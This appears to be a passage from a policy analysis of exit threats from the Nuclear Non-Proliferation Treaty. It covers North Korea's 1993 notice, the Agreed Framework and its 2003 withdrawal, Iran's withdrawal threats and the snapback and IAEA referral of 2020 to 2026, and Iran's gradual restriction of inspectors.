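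In May North Korea began unloading the fuel from its small reactor. The IAEA had asked for this to be done in an orderly way, because the fuel's history could show whether it was the reactor's first load, as the government claimed. If it was the second, the first could have supplied the missing plutonium. Operators instead removed the roughly 8,000 rods quickly and without the order needed for the analysis. This destroyed much of the evidence about the past and gave the country material for another three to five bombs, according to Dembinski.

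The Board responded on 10 June by suspending all technical assistance except medical aid. Twenty-eight states voted in favour, Libya voted against, and four, including China, abstained. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA and, despite the agency's objections, considered itself no longer obliged to admit inspectors.

On 16 June the United States proposed that the Security Council impose sanctions in stages. It was also organising a coalition that could impose sanctions without the Council, and Russia had joined after winning support for an international conference. But North Korea had warned that sanctions would mean war, and South Korea and Japan, which a war would have harmed most, wanted to move gradually. China had publicly promised to support North Korea but was apparently also pressing it to settle. American leaders seriously considered military action, according to the International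 Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*.

Former US president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Clinton, 1994) records the understanding that followed. While talks continued, North Korea would not refuel the reactor or reprocess the spent fuel, and would let IAEA inspectors and equipment stay at Yongbyon. The United States would suspend its push for sanctions. Kim died soon afterwards, but the talks resumed in Geneva in August.

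### The Agreed Framework

On 21 October 1994 Gallucci and Kang signed the Agreed Framework (IAEA, *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, 1994). North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and related plants within a month, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle the reactors and plants. It would store its spent fuel safely, and the two governments would find a way to dispose of the fuel without reprocessing it in North Korea.

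In return, the United States would organise a consortium to supply two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Such reactors are less convenient for making bomb material, and North Korea would have to import their fuel. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy oil, with deliveries rising to 500,000 tons a year. The two governments would reduce trade barriers and move towards diplomatic relations, and the United States would give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

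North Korea also promised to remain in the NPT, but it did not have to settle the original dispute for years. It had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement only once the consortium had completed "a significant portion" of the reactor project, but before the consortium delivered key nuclear components. North Korea would then have to take every step the IAEA judged necessary to check its 1992 list. Fischer reports that observers expected these terms to keep inspectors out of the two suspected waste sites for at least another five to seven years.

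South Korea was to pay more than $2 billion of the reactors' estimated $4 billion cost, and Japan and the United States were to pay most of the rest.

### What the exit threat bought

North Korea had several sources of leverage, and the order of events helps to separate them.

| North Korea's gain | Date | Probable main leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with the United States and security assurances | June 1993 | The notice of withdrawal |
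| Gallucci's private promise on special inspections | June 1993 | The notice, and the risk that North Korea would end the talks |
| A pause in the push for sanctions | June 1994 | The risk of war and China's position |
| Reactors and fuel oil | October 1994 | The plutonium programme |
| Delay in opening the two sites | October 1994 | The refusal since 1993, reinforced by the other pressures |

By itself, the notice seems to have gained North Korea fairly little. The United States gave up little by offering the assurances, since it already promised NPT members that it would not strike them first with nuclear weapons. Neither the Board nor Blix withdrew the demand for inspection. North Korea mainly got time, a direct channel to Washington, and wording that preserved its threat to withdraw.

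North Korea secured a promise of reactors and oil sixteen months after suspending its notice of withdrawal, and after unloading enough reactor fuel for several more bombs. According to Fischer, the United States decided that it could live without knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not accept further separation, even if North Korea declared all of it and put it under inspection. The NPT allows members to separate plutonium under safeguards, so North Korea could have done what the governments in Volpe's study did and used its programme as leverage without threatening to leave.

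Still, one cannot separate the pressures completely. A plutonium plant is more frightening in a country that might soon have no inspectors, and the Agreed Framework included a promise to remain in the treaty, which the United States presumably valued. The delay in opening the two sites was the concession most closely related to the original exit threat, because North Korea had given notice rather than admit the inspectors and still had not admitted them more than a year and a half later.

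It is also unclear whether North Korea would have left the treaty in June 1993. An analyst who had visited the country that May argued in the Nautilus Institute's *Dynamics of Non Proliferation in Korea* that its leaders had not yet decided whether to build a deployable weapon or to keep a small nuclear option and trade the rest for better relations. If he was right, North Korea had no settled bottom line for the American negotiators to discover.

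The bargaining model treats the enforcers as a single actor, but in this case the IAEA and the United States acted separately. The IAEA continued enforcement, while the United States made concessions that the agency could not have offered, in exchange for a freeze. The agency's firmness may have helped the Americans bargain, since its findings kept sanctions on the agenda. But the agency then had to accept an agreement that postponed its inspection.

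### Was it a good bargain?

The best evidence for the Agreed Framework is the freeze on plutonium production, which the International Peace Institute says was verified from 1995 to 2002. In 2003 Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat, estimated that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Hubbard was not a neutral judge, since he had belonged to the American delegation in June 1993, but his figure is not absurd. Fischer writes that the larger unfinished reactor at Yongbyon was due for completion in 1995 and could have made enough plutonium each year for five to ten warheads. Seven years of that would have supplied 35 to 70, if the reactor had opened on time and worked as planned. North Korea was also building a bigger reactor elsewhere.

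Dembinski adds that North Korea agreed to abandon reprocessing and a whole line of reactors, which the NPT did not require. In his view, the reactors and oil it was promised were compensation for this additional restraint. He concludes that the agreement was probably the best one available, given the danger of war and the reluctance of China, South Korea and Japan to impose serious sanctions. Fischer also finds that the critics had no credible alternative.

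Those critics complained that North Korea was getting modern reactors and free oil for stopping something it should never have started, and that other states would follow its example. Dembinski supported the deal but accepted much of this criticism. He wrote that the deal "rewards blatant misconduct" and let North Korea renegotiate which safeguards duties it would obey. Blix called this "à la carte-ism" and had spent two years trying to prevent it.

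The later record on inspections supports the critics. The IAEA calculated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to check the 1992 list, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. In 2002, after 17 rounds of technical talks, the agency reported that it had made no progress on the main issues. Inspectors never verified the list. The CIA estimated that one or two weapons' worth of plutonium remained unaccounted for. North Korea was also working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb that the monitored freeze at Yongbyon did not block.

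It is harder to tell whether the deal encouraged imitators. No other state had left the NPT by 2026, which counts against the worst predictions, but a government could learn to bargain as North Korea did without ever wanting to leave the treaty.

The case for the freeze seems stronger than the case against it, at least for the years it held. A larger plutonium arsenal in the 1990s would have been a serious and lasting danger, and nobody had an obviously safer way to prevent it. The delay in opening the two sites is harder to defend. North Korea had little reason to open them early, and the consortium could not deliver the main reactor parts until it did, so each side could wait for the other. By 2002 the consortium expected to deliver those parts in mid-2005, more than twelve years after Blix first asked for access.

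### One day of notice

The Agreed Framework broke down over enrichment. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a uranium programme, which North Korea then denied. Some members of the Bush administration had opposed the agreement from the start. John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". The consortium stopped the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze, and by the end of the month it had cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out.

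On 6 January 2003 the IAEA Board called on North Korea to cooperate urgently and warned that it would otherwise be in further non-compliance. Four days later North Korea declared that it was leaving the NPT. In its statement, published in KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), it accused the United States of instigating the Board's resolution, much as it had in its 1993 notice. The exit was to take effect the next day. North Korea argued that it had already given notice in March 1993 and had suspended that notice with one day left, so only that day had to pass.

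This argument depends on a state being able to pause its notice period and resume it later. Article X of the NPT does not provide for that, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention only lets a state revoke its notice. If the joint statement of 1993 amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give a new three months' notice and could not have left before 10 April 2003. The notice period would also lose much of its purpose if a state could use all but one day of it, then withdraw on a day's notice in a different crisis ten years later. On the other hand, the United States had joined a statement in which North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". Washington could reply that the same sentence described the decision as unilateral.

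The three months had passed by April 2003 however they are counted, so the date alone probably doesn't explain why the dispute continued. Governments also had practical reasons not to acknowledge the exit. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, which North Korea did not attend, the chair held its nameplate aside so that nobody had to rule on whether it was still a member. UN documents still listed it as a party in 2010, with a note that its status was uncertain.

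The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for this reluctance. If North Korea came back, it would be better if its withdrawal had never been made official. If the other members accepted that it had left, they would have to either punish it for using a right that Article X gives every member or do nothing, which would make it look acceptable to prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. They would also have to recognise a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had promised as a member not to build nuclear weapons and then left.

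The uncertainty did not restrain North Korea much. It said in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. That September, in talks with the United States and four other countries, it promised to give them up and return to the NPT, so it was still bargaining with its membership after declaring that it had left. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

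## Iran's threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2020–2026

Iran has never given notice that it would leave the NPT, unlike North Korea, which gave notice once and then bargained with it for ten years. Instead, Iranian politicians have repeatedly raised the possibility of leaving since 2018, and in 2020, 2025 and 2026 the enforcers had to decide whether to act despite the threat.

### The 2015 deal and snapback

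In 2006 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. The Council told Iran to halt certain activities and, when it did not, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it for fifteen years, and to accept closer inspection. The other countries agreed to lift their nuclear sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which ended the earlier sanctions but allowed them to return.

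Western governments feared that Iran might break the deal and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. Snapback got around the veto. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep the sanctions relief. Russia could not prevent this with a veto, because it would only be blocking the resolution that helped Iran. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution if it otherwise had enough votes to pass.

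The deal also had a slower procedure for disputes. A complaint went to a commission of the deal's members for fifteen days and could then go to their foreign ministers for fifteen more. An advisory panel could also consider it. After a final five days in the commission, a state that was still dissatisfied could take the matter to the Council and start the thirty-day period. The members could agree to extend the earlier stages.

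In the bargaining model's terms, snapback came close to an assured penalty. But it penalized breaches of the 2015 deal, not withdrawal from the NPT, so a state could face it while still in the treaty and leave afterward. It would also expire on 18 October 2025 if nobody had used it. The text of the deal records Iran's position that restored sanctions would be grounds to stop keeping its side, but a threat to leave the NPT went considerably further.

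### January 2020: Zarif's threat

President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Hardliners in Iran's parliament and military warned at the time that a complete collapse of the deal could make Iran reconsider its membership of the NPT, according to TRT Global's Armenian-language explainer *Իրանը սպառնում է դուրս գալ Միջուկային պայմանագրից*. Iran at first kept to its commitments, but in 2019 it began to exceed the deal's limits in steps, which it described as a response to losing sanctions relief. On 5 January 2020, two days after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

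Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure on 14 January. Six days later Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave the NPT if the Europeans sent its case to the Security Council. The threat was unusually precise. Zarif had named the step that would trigger the exit, so the three governments knew exactly how to avoid it.

On 24 January 2020 Josep Borrell, the EU foreign policy chief, who coordinated the nuclear deal's dispute procedure, extended its timetable and said that everyone agreed more time was needed. The members of the deal met in Vienna in February, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not refer the dispute to the UN Security Council that year.

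Zarif's threat may have added to the three governments' caution, but they would quite likely have delayed without it. They had said when they opened the procedure that they wanted to save the deal and were not joining the American campaign of "maximum pressure". A referral would probably have brought back the UN sanctions and ended the deal, so they had little to gain by enforcing and a lot to lose even if Iran stayed in the NPT.

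The United States then tried to trigger snapback. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020, and on 14 August the Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend it. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the nuclear deal. He argued that the United States could still invoke snapback because resolution 2231 listed it as a participant in the deal, although Trump had left the deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's presidency declined to act on the notification. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back in force, but almost all other governments disregarded the announcement. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

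Iran did not need to threaten to leave the treaty in this round, because US allies had refused to support the US attempt at snapback. Snapback could not be vetoed, but it still required other governments to accept that the state using it had the right to do so.

### 2025: snapback goes ahead

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The German broadcaster DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its underground plant at Fordow. This first response did not involve leaving the treaty. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany asked the Security Council for snapback of UN sanctions, seven weeks before that option expired.

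Within days of the first Israeli strikes, Iran's parliament was preparing a bill to leave the NPT. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said the government would have to carry out whatever parliament decided, but that the proposal was at an early stage, TRT Global reported. Lawmakers called for withdrawal again after the European request.

The three governments responded by offering to postpone snapback if Iran would resume talks with the United States, meet its safeguards obligations and deal with its stock of highly enriched uranium. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, describes how the offer failed. On 9 September, in Cairo, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, agreed on a procedure for restarting inspections. The Europeans thought it inadequate because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites.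 Araghchi said that Iran and France had made progress on a compromise but that France could not get American approval for it. The Europeans said that Iran had not engaged seriously.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, five short of the nine votes a resolution needs. On 26 September President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would not leave the NPT in response. The sanctions returned two days later.

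The enforcers went ahead despite the threat, which may have been a bluff. Pezeshkian dropped it with two days left in which it might in theory have been useful. This suggests that his government had never wanted to carry it out, or at least that by then it cared more about reassuring other countries than about frightening three European ones. The enforcers also had less freedom to wait than in 2020, when they could hold off on snapback and use it later. By September 2025 the deadline was so close that giving way without an agreed extension meant losing snapback for good.

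Iran retaliated without leaving the treaty. It said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, then formally cancelled it after the Board passed another resolution in November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Araghchi said the United States and the three European states had "killed" the agreement, according to the state newspaper Iran Daily (*Tehran decries IAEA's 'illegal' resolution, vows countermeasures*). Russia and China's refusal to recognise the restored sanctions made them easier for Iran to withstand.

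### The date of the non-compliance finding

The Board's referral of September 2026 rested on a finding of non-compliance made on 12 June 2025. In the third paragraph of that day's resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board recalled that finding and regretted that Iran had not remedied the problem "over the past 12 months". The 2026 resolution passed by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions. These documents contradict Arms Control Today, which dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites.

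The finding against Iran concerned particles of human-processed uranium that inspectors had found at places Iran never declared. It could not have been about access to buildings damaged by Israeli strikes, because it was made the day before the first one. The IAEA concluded that three of the undeclared places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran gave no explanation that the agency found technically credible, so the agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept where inspectors could not monitor it. The 2026 resolution added a separate complaint about declared uranium that inspectors had been unable to check for a year.

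The 2025 resolution also put off the report to the Security Council, saying that the Board would decide on its "timing and content" later.

### 2026: referral in the middle of a war

The Board continued to delay reporting Iran. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a UK government statement on behalf of the referral's sponsors, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, lists the meetings in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 at which the Board could have reported Iran but did not. It says that members wanted to give Iran time to choose a different path, and does not mention any fear that Iran would leave the NPT. This omission proves little, because diplomats would be unlikely to express such a fear publicly, but there were other good reasons to wait, including talks between Iran and the United States.

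On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. In mid-June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on ending the war, which set out a plan for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the IAEA report of 13 November, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. Associated Press (2026) reported that in the week of the Board's vote American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran fired on American targets in Jordan.

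By then a withdrawal bill had been before Iran's parliament since late March. Deputy speaker Ali Nikzad said parliament was studying the international consequences of leaving before putting the proposal to a vote, according to the Romanian report *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare* by Antena 3. The Board still referred Iran to the Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. It was the first such referral in twenty years.

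Ten days later Al Jazeera published an interview with Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. He said that Iran had not decided whether to leave the treaty and that its decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on US behavior* (2026). He also set out Iran's terms for ending the war, which were a halt to fighting on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and an end to the American naval blockade.

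The referral has changed little so far. It imposed no sanctions by itself, and bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that any further measures would face possible Russian and Chinese vetoes. The enforcers had already used snapback, the one instrument that could not be vetoed. Iran has neither left the treaty nor readmitted inspectors to the damaged sites, although Pezeshkian said on 24 September that it would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

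Calls to leave the treaty grew stronger. In October, according to Khatiri, the hardline Paydari Front and a former foreign minister, Manuchehr Mottaki, called for withdrawal. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called examining a possible withdrawal an "inevitable necessity" and asked for a review of Iran's defence doctrine, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). The Assembly was more senior than the lawmakers who had made most of the earlier threats, but it asked the authorities to study leaving and follow the leader's guidance, not to leave.

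By early December 2026 Iran had given no publicly known notice of withdrawal. The Urdu service of the Iranian news agency ABNA reported in *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی* that an organisation of pro-government academics had sent parliament a draft law under which Iran would withdraw without a vote if nuclear sites were attacked again.

### Iran's own case

Iran's complaint begins with the 2015 deal, in which it accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Iran was keeping its commitments when the United States left the deal, and the Europeans later used Iran's breaches to bring sanctions back. In March 2026, Baghaei expressed a broader grievance, asking what benefit there was in a treaty whose stronger parties denied Iran its rights and then attacked its nuclear facilities, according to Reuters' *Iranian Lawmakers Review Possibility of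 Leaving NPT* (2026). He also said that Iran would respect the treaty as long as it was a member.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), gave the fullest legal statement in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, on the day of the referral. He argued that no country could open its sites to inspectors while another was bombing them and threatening to do it again. The IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors in 2025 because it thought they were in danger. He relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention, which deal with obligations that have become impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstances. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of nuclear material, and that the Board had closed its file on Iran's past work in 2015.

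Part of this argument is strong. The attacks did make some inspections dangerous, and Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The United States also put the enforcers in an awkward position by sponsoring a resolution that demanded access to buildings it had bombed.

Iran's case against the original finding is weaker. Baghaei said that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, but the Board had made its finding before them. Grossi answered the point about 2015 in a letter of 13 October 2026, writing that the recent resolutions dealt with possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020. Article 19 of the safeguards agreement also does not require the Board to show that Iran diverted anything. Najafi's use of Articles 61 and 62 is hard to follow, because he said they allow a state to suspend an obligation and then said that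 Iran had suspended nothing and was merely unable to perform. The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Najafi called the resolution dangerous, counterproductive and an abuse of power, but he did not threaten to leave the NPT. He argued throughout that Iran was a member wronged by other members.

### Answers to enforcement and answers to bombing

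Iran has made some of these threats in response to enforcement and others in response to attacks. The two kinds are easy to confuse, partly because the United States has both taken part in enforcement and attacked Iran.

| Date | Who spoke of leaving | What had just happened | What the threat was mainly aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Foreign Minister Zarif | Europeans opened the dispute procedure | Enforcement |
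| June 2025 | Parliament | Israeli strikes, a day after the Board's finding | Military attack, with the finding as a second grievance |
| August–September 2025 | Lawmakers | Europeans requested snapback | Enforcement |
| March 2026 | Parliament | American and Israeli attacks | Military attack |
| September 2026 | Rezaei | Board's referral, with the war still going on | The war, the blockade and frozen assets |
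| November 2026 | Assembly of Experts | Months of war and debate | A change of defence policy |

Only the threats of January 2020 and late summer 2025 were clearly attempts to stop enforcement. The IAEA Board could not have persuaded Iran to drop the others by making concessions, because it does not control the American navy or the Israeli air force. Rezaei's demands after the referral did not include withdrawing the referral.

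Iranians who want to leave the treaty because of the attacks also give a different reason. In a statement in March 2026, Iran's parliament argued that the IAEA had failed to protect Iran's right to peaceful technology and that leaving would stop American and Israeli intelligence-gathering, according to Report's *Iran may withdraw from Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). If inspections help an enemy choose targets, they are part of the military danger, and softer enforcement would not remove that danger. Attacks also give Iran a stronger case for withdrawal under Article X than sanctions do, and Rezaei seems to have had that in mind when he said that American and Israeli actions allowed Iran to withdraw.

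This makes Iran's record less useful as evidence about exit threats than its length suggests. The 2025 round is the clearest test of enforcement in the face of a threat, but it is an imperfect one because it came two months after a war.

### Why Iran has threatened and stayed

Fear of attack is the most obvious reason for Iran to stay in the NPT. A state that leaves looks as if it has decided to build a bomb, and its enemies may strike before it can. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, warned in autumn 2026 that withdrawal could suggest Iran was moving towards nuclear weapons and that other countries could then act against it.

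Fear that leaving would provoke an attack probably explains much of Iran's caution before June 2025. It has explained less since then, because Iran has been attacked in two wars while still a member. Its leaders should weigh how much extra danger leaving would bring, and that has surely shrunk. The timing of the threats gives mixed evidence. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported an intense debate just as the result of the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely, which is what one would expect if fear had been keeping people quiet. On the same day, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that there was no need for military action, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. But lawmakers introduced the March bill during the war,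 and the danger of attack remained in November. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November.

Russian and Chinese support reduces what Iran loses by staying in the treaty, since the two can veto new UN sanctions and have rejected the restored ones. In the model's terms, c is small, and a state that loses little under enforcement has little reason to leave. Their support also depends to some extent on Iran's membership. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, from Hezbollah's television channel Al-Manar, reports a joint statement by the three countries at the Board's November meeting. They said that the attacks had put the credibility of the safeguards system at risk and that inspections could fully resume only after the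 aggression and the threats had ended. They cited Iran's acceptance of inspections at its Bushehr power station as proof of good faith, an argument Iran could not use from outside the treaty. Bushehr also runs on Russian uranium, which Russia could lawfully supply after an exit only if safeguards still covered the fuel.

This explanation fits 2026 better than 2025, when Russia and China couldn't stop snapback. There is also no direct evidence that either government has told Iran to stay in the treaty, though indifference would be surprising.

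A third possibility is that the threat is more useful if Iran doesn't carry it out, because a state that has left the treaty can no longer threaten to leave. Rezaei seems to have understood this. In his interview he kept the decision open, tied it to American conduct and stated his demands. North Korea's suspended notice of withdrawal served a similar purpose, but Iran has not given notice, so it faces no deadline.

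Iran has gained very little from threatening to leave the treaty. In 2020 it may have gained some delay that it would probably have had anyway. In 2025 it got a conditional offer that came to nothing, and in 2026 the Board went ahead with the referral. Each time Iran stayed, it gave the enforcers a reason to take the next threat less seriously. Iran also weakened its threat by keeping inspectors out, which left the enforcers with less to lose. In 2020 an exit would have ended a large, working inspection system. By the sponsors' account, Iran allowed no access to any nuclear facility in the reporting period before the 2026 referral. An exit would still have ended Iran's valuable promise not to build nuclear weapons.

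Divided authority explains the number of threats well. Lawmakers, clerics and officials can all talk about leaving, and most of them do not have to deal with the consequences. A bill that passed parliament would still need approval from the twelve-member Guardian Council, which can veto laws. In November, a day after Rezaei told state television that Iran might not remain a member of the treaty after another war, Araghchi said that Iran upheld its commitments under it.

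Parliament's failure to pass the withdrawal bill in more than eight months looks more like a decision from above to wait than like deadlock, although the war also kept parliament from meeting normally for part of that time. Mottaki claimed that all 290 members would support leaving the treaty if Mojtaba Khamenei agreed. That was surely an exaggeration, but it shows whose permission he thought mattered. Parliament can evidently act when the leader wants a law. In late November, after the government had been slow to propose an overhaul of the intelligence ministry, parliament approved one. Its speaker said this followed Khamenei's directive (The National, *Iran overhauls intelligence ministry on Mojtaba Khamenei's orders*, 2026).

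Russian and Chinese protection and the value of keeping the option to leave seem to best explain why Iran stayed in the treaty. Fear of attack seems to have mattered mainly in the earlier years. This assessment depends on what Khamenei wants, which outsiders know little about. He had not appeared in public since his appointment in March.

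## Restricting inspectors without leaving the treaty

Iran has stayed in the NPT, but since 2021 it has let the IAEA's inspectors see less and less. By November 2026 they could visit only one nuclear site, the Bushehr power station, and they could not tell where the country's most sensitive uranium was.

For a government that objects to inspection, restricting inspectors has several advantages over leaving the treaty. It can cut access gradually and see how the enforcers react before going further. It can also restore access as a concession, for example by reinstalling a camera it had removed as a penalty. And it keeps the benefits of membership, which for Iran include Russian fuel for Bushehr and the support of governments that would find an exit hard to defend.

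Restrictions also do harm immediately. A threat to leave doesn't reduce inspectors' access until the state carries it out, but when a camera stops recording, the gap in the record grows every day. This gives the enforcers a reason to make a deal quickly, while enough of the record remains to be useful.

### Iran's steps from 2021 to 2025

Iran's first step was to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access than the ordinary safeguards agreement. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, the month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and again from January 2016 under the nuclear deal. It stopped again on 23 February 2021. A recent Iranian law required this because American sanctions were still in place.

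Inspectors could no longer visit undeclared places at short notice. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), they also could no longer monitor centrifuge workshops, heavy water production or uranium ore concentrate. Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older rule normally lets the state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. But inspectors still went to the enrichment plants, and were at Fordow and Natanz in the week the bombing began in June 2025.

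Shortly before the 2021 cut-off, Grossi negotiated a temporary arrangement in Tehran. Monitoring equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings and give them to the IAEA only if it got sanctions relief. Otherwise it would erase them. The two sides extended the arrangement to June 2021 and later agreed on how to service the equipment, but the sanctions stayed and the IAEA did not get the recordings.

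Iran soon used the stopgap as leverage. Britain, France and Germany had prepared a resolution criticizing Iran for the Board's meeting in March 2021. Iran warned that it would end the arrangement if the Board passed the resolution, and the three governments dropped it. Grossi had also persuaded Iran to hold talks about unexplained uranium traces, so the warning was probably not the only reason they did so.

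On 8 June 2022 the Board voted by 30 to two, with three abstentions, to criticise Iran for still not explaining the traces. Iran responded by removing the monitoring equipment that the 2015 deal had added, including 27 cameras. It had begun switching some of it off just before the vote. About 40 cameras required by the ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in place. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to reconstruct the record. In 2025 the IAEA reported that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made.

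Iran's gains this time are less clear. The Board passed another critical resolution that November, so removing the cameras had not deterred it. But Iran could now make centrifuges unobserved, and it could offer to restore the cameras. In March 2023, it agreed with Grossi to allow more monitoring, and inspectors reinstalled a few cameras that spring.

In September 2023, after Western governments criticised it at another Board meeting, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Grossi said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. The safeguards agreement lets a state reject individual inspectors, so Iran could say it was only using a right. The agency lost enrichment experts who knew the plants well, although it was not short of people and still had 122 inspectors approved for Iran two years later. The Board passed no further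 resolution on Iran until June 2024, but Western governments had other reasons for wanting calm in that period, so the barring of inspectors probably does not explain the whole delay.

The next step followed the war of June 2025. The IAEA had stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July President Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until certain conditions were met, including guaranteed security for nuclear sites and scientists, according to *Iran orders suspension of cooperation with UN nuclear agency* (Stockdale, 2025). The law ended inspectors' routine access even to sites that had not been bombed. Iran's Supreme National Security Council would now decide when cooperation could resume, which gave Iran control over each visit.

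The possibility of exit probably helped Iran here without Iran having to leave. Stockdale notes that experts had feared Iran would end its cooperation altogether or leave the NPT. A suspension could look moderate by comparison.

### The Cairo arrangement

During the summer, Grossi proposed a plan for restoring inspections. Iran would send a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the bombed plants, and inspections of undamaged sites would resume with the usual notice. He and Araghchi signed an arrangement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that roughly followed this plan. Iran promised the report "at the earliest possible time", and experts from both sides would review how to inspect each facility.

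Neither side published the text, and they described it differently. Grossi said there was a clear understanding of inspection procedures. According to Davenport, Araghchi told Iranian television that the two sides would still have to discuss the nature of access, based on reports that Iran would issue. In practice, this let Iran decide when the part about the bombed sites would begin.

The agency tested the arrangement at once, giving notice on 10 and 11 September of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more at the nuclear centre in Isfahan. Iran at first allowed only a visit to the Tehran research reactor. Later in the autumn it opened all four Tehran facilities, and it continued to admit inspectors to Bushehr. The IAEA reported that on 11 November Iran pointed out that there had been 11 inspections since the end of August and suggested that a cooperative approach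 would make more possible. Iran added that any cooperation depended on its security council.

Davenport writes, citing the agency's report, that Iran had taken no steps to implement the arrangement. That is true of the bombed sites, which nobody had visited and on which Iran had sent no report. But according to the same agency report, Iran had begun to open the undamaged sites.

Iran said in late September, when the UN sanctions returned, that it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, but by 12 November it had still not officially notified the IAEA. For about seven weeks, Iran could tell its public that the arrangement was over while still using it to deal with the agency. It formally ended the arrangement on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium.

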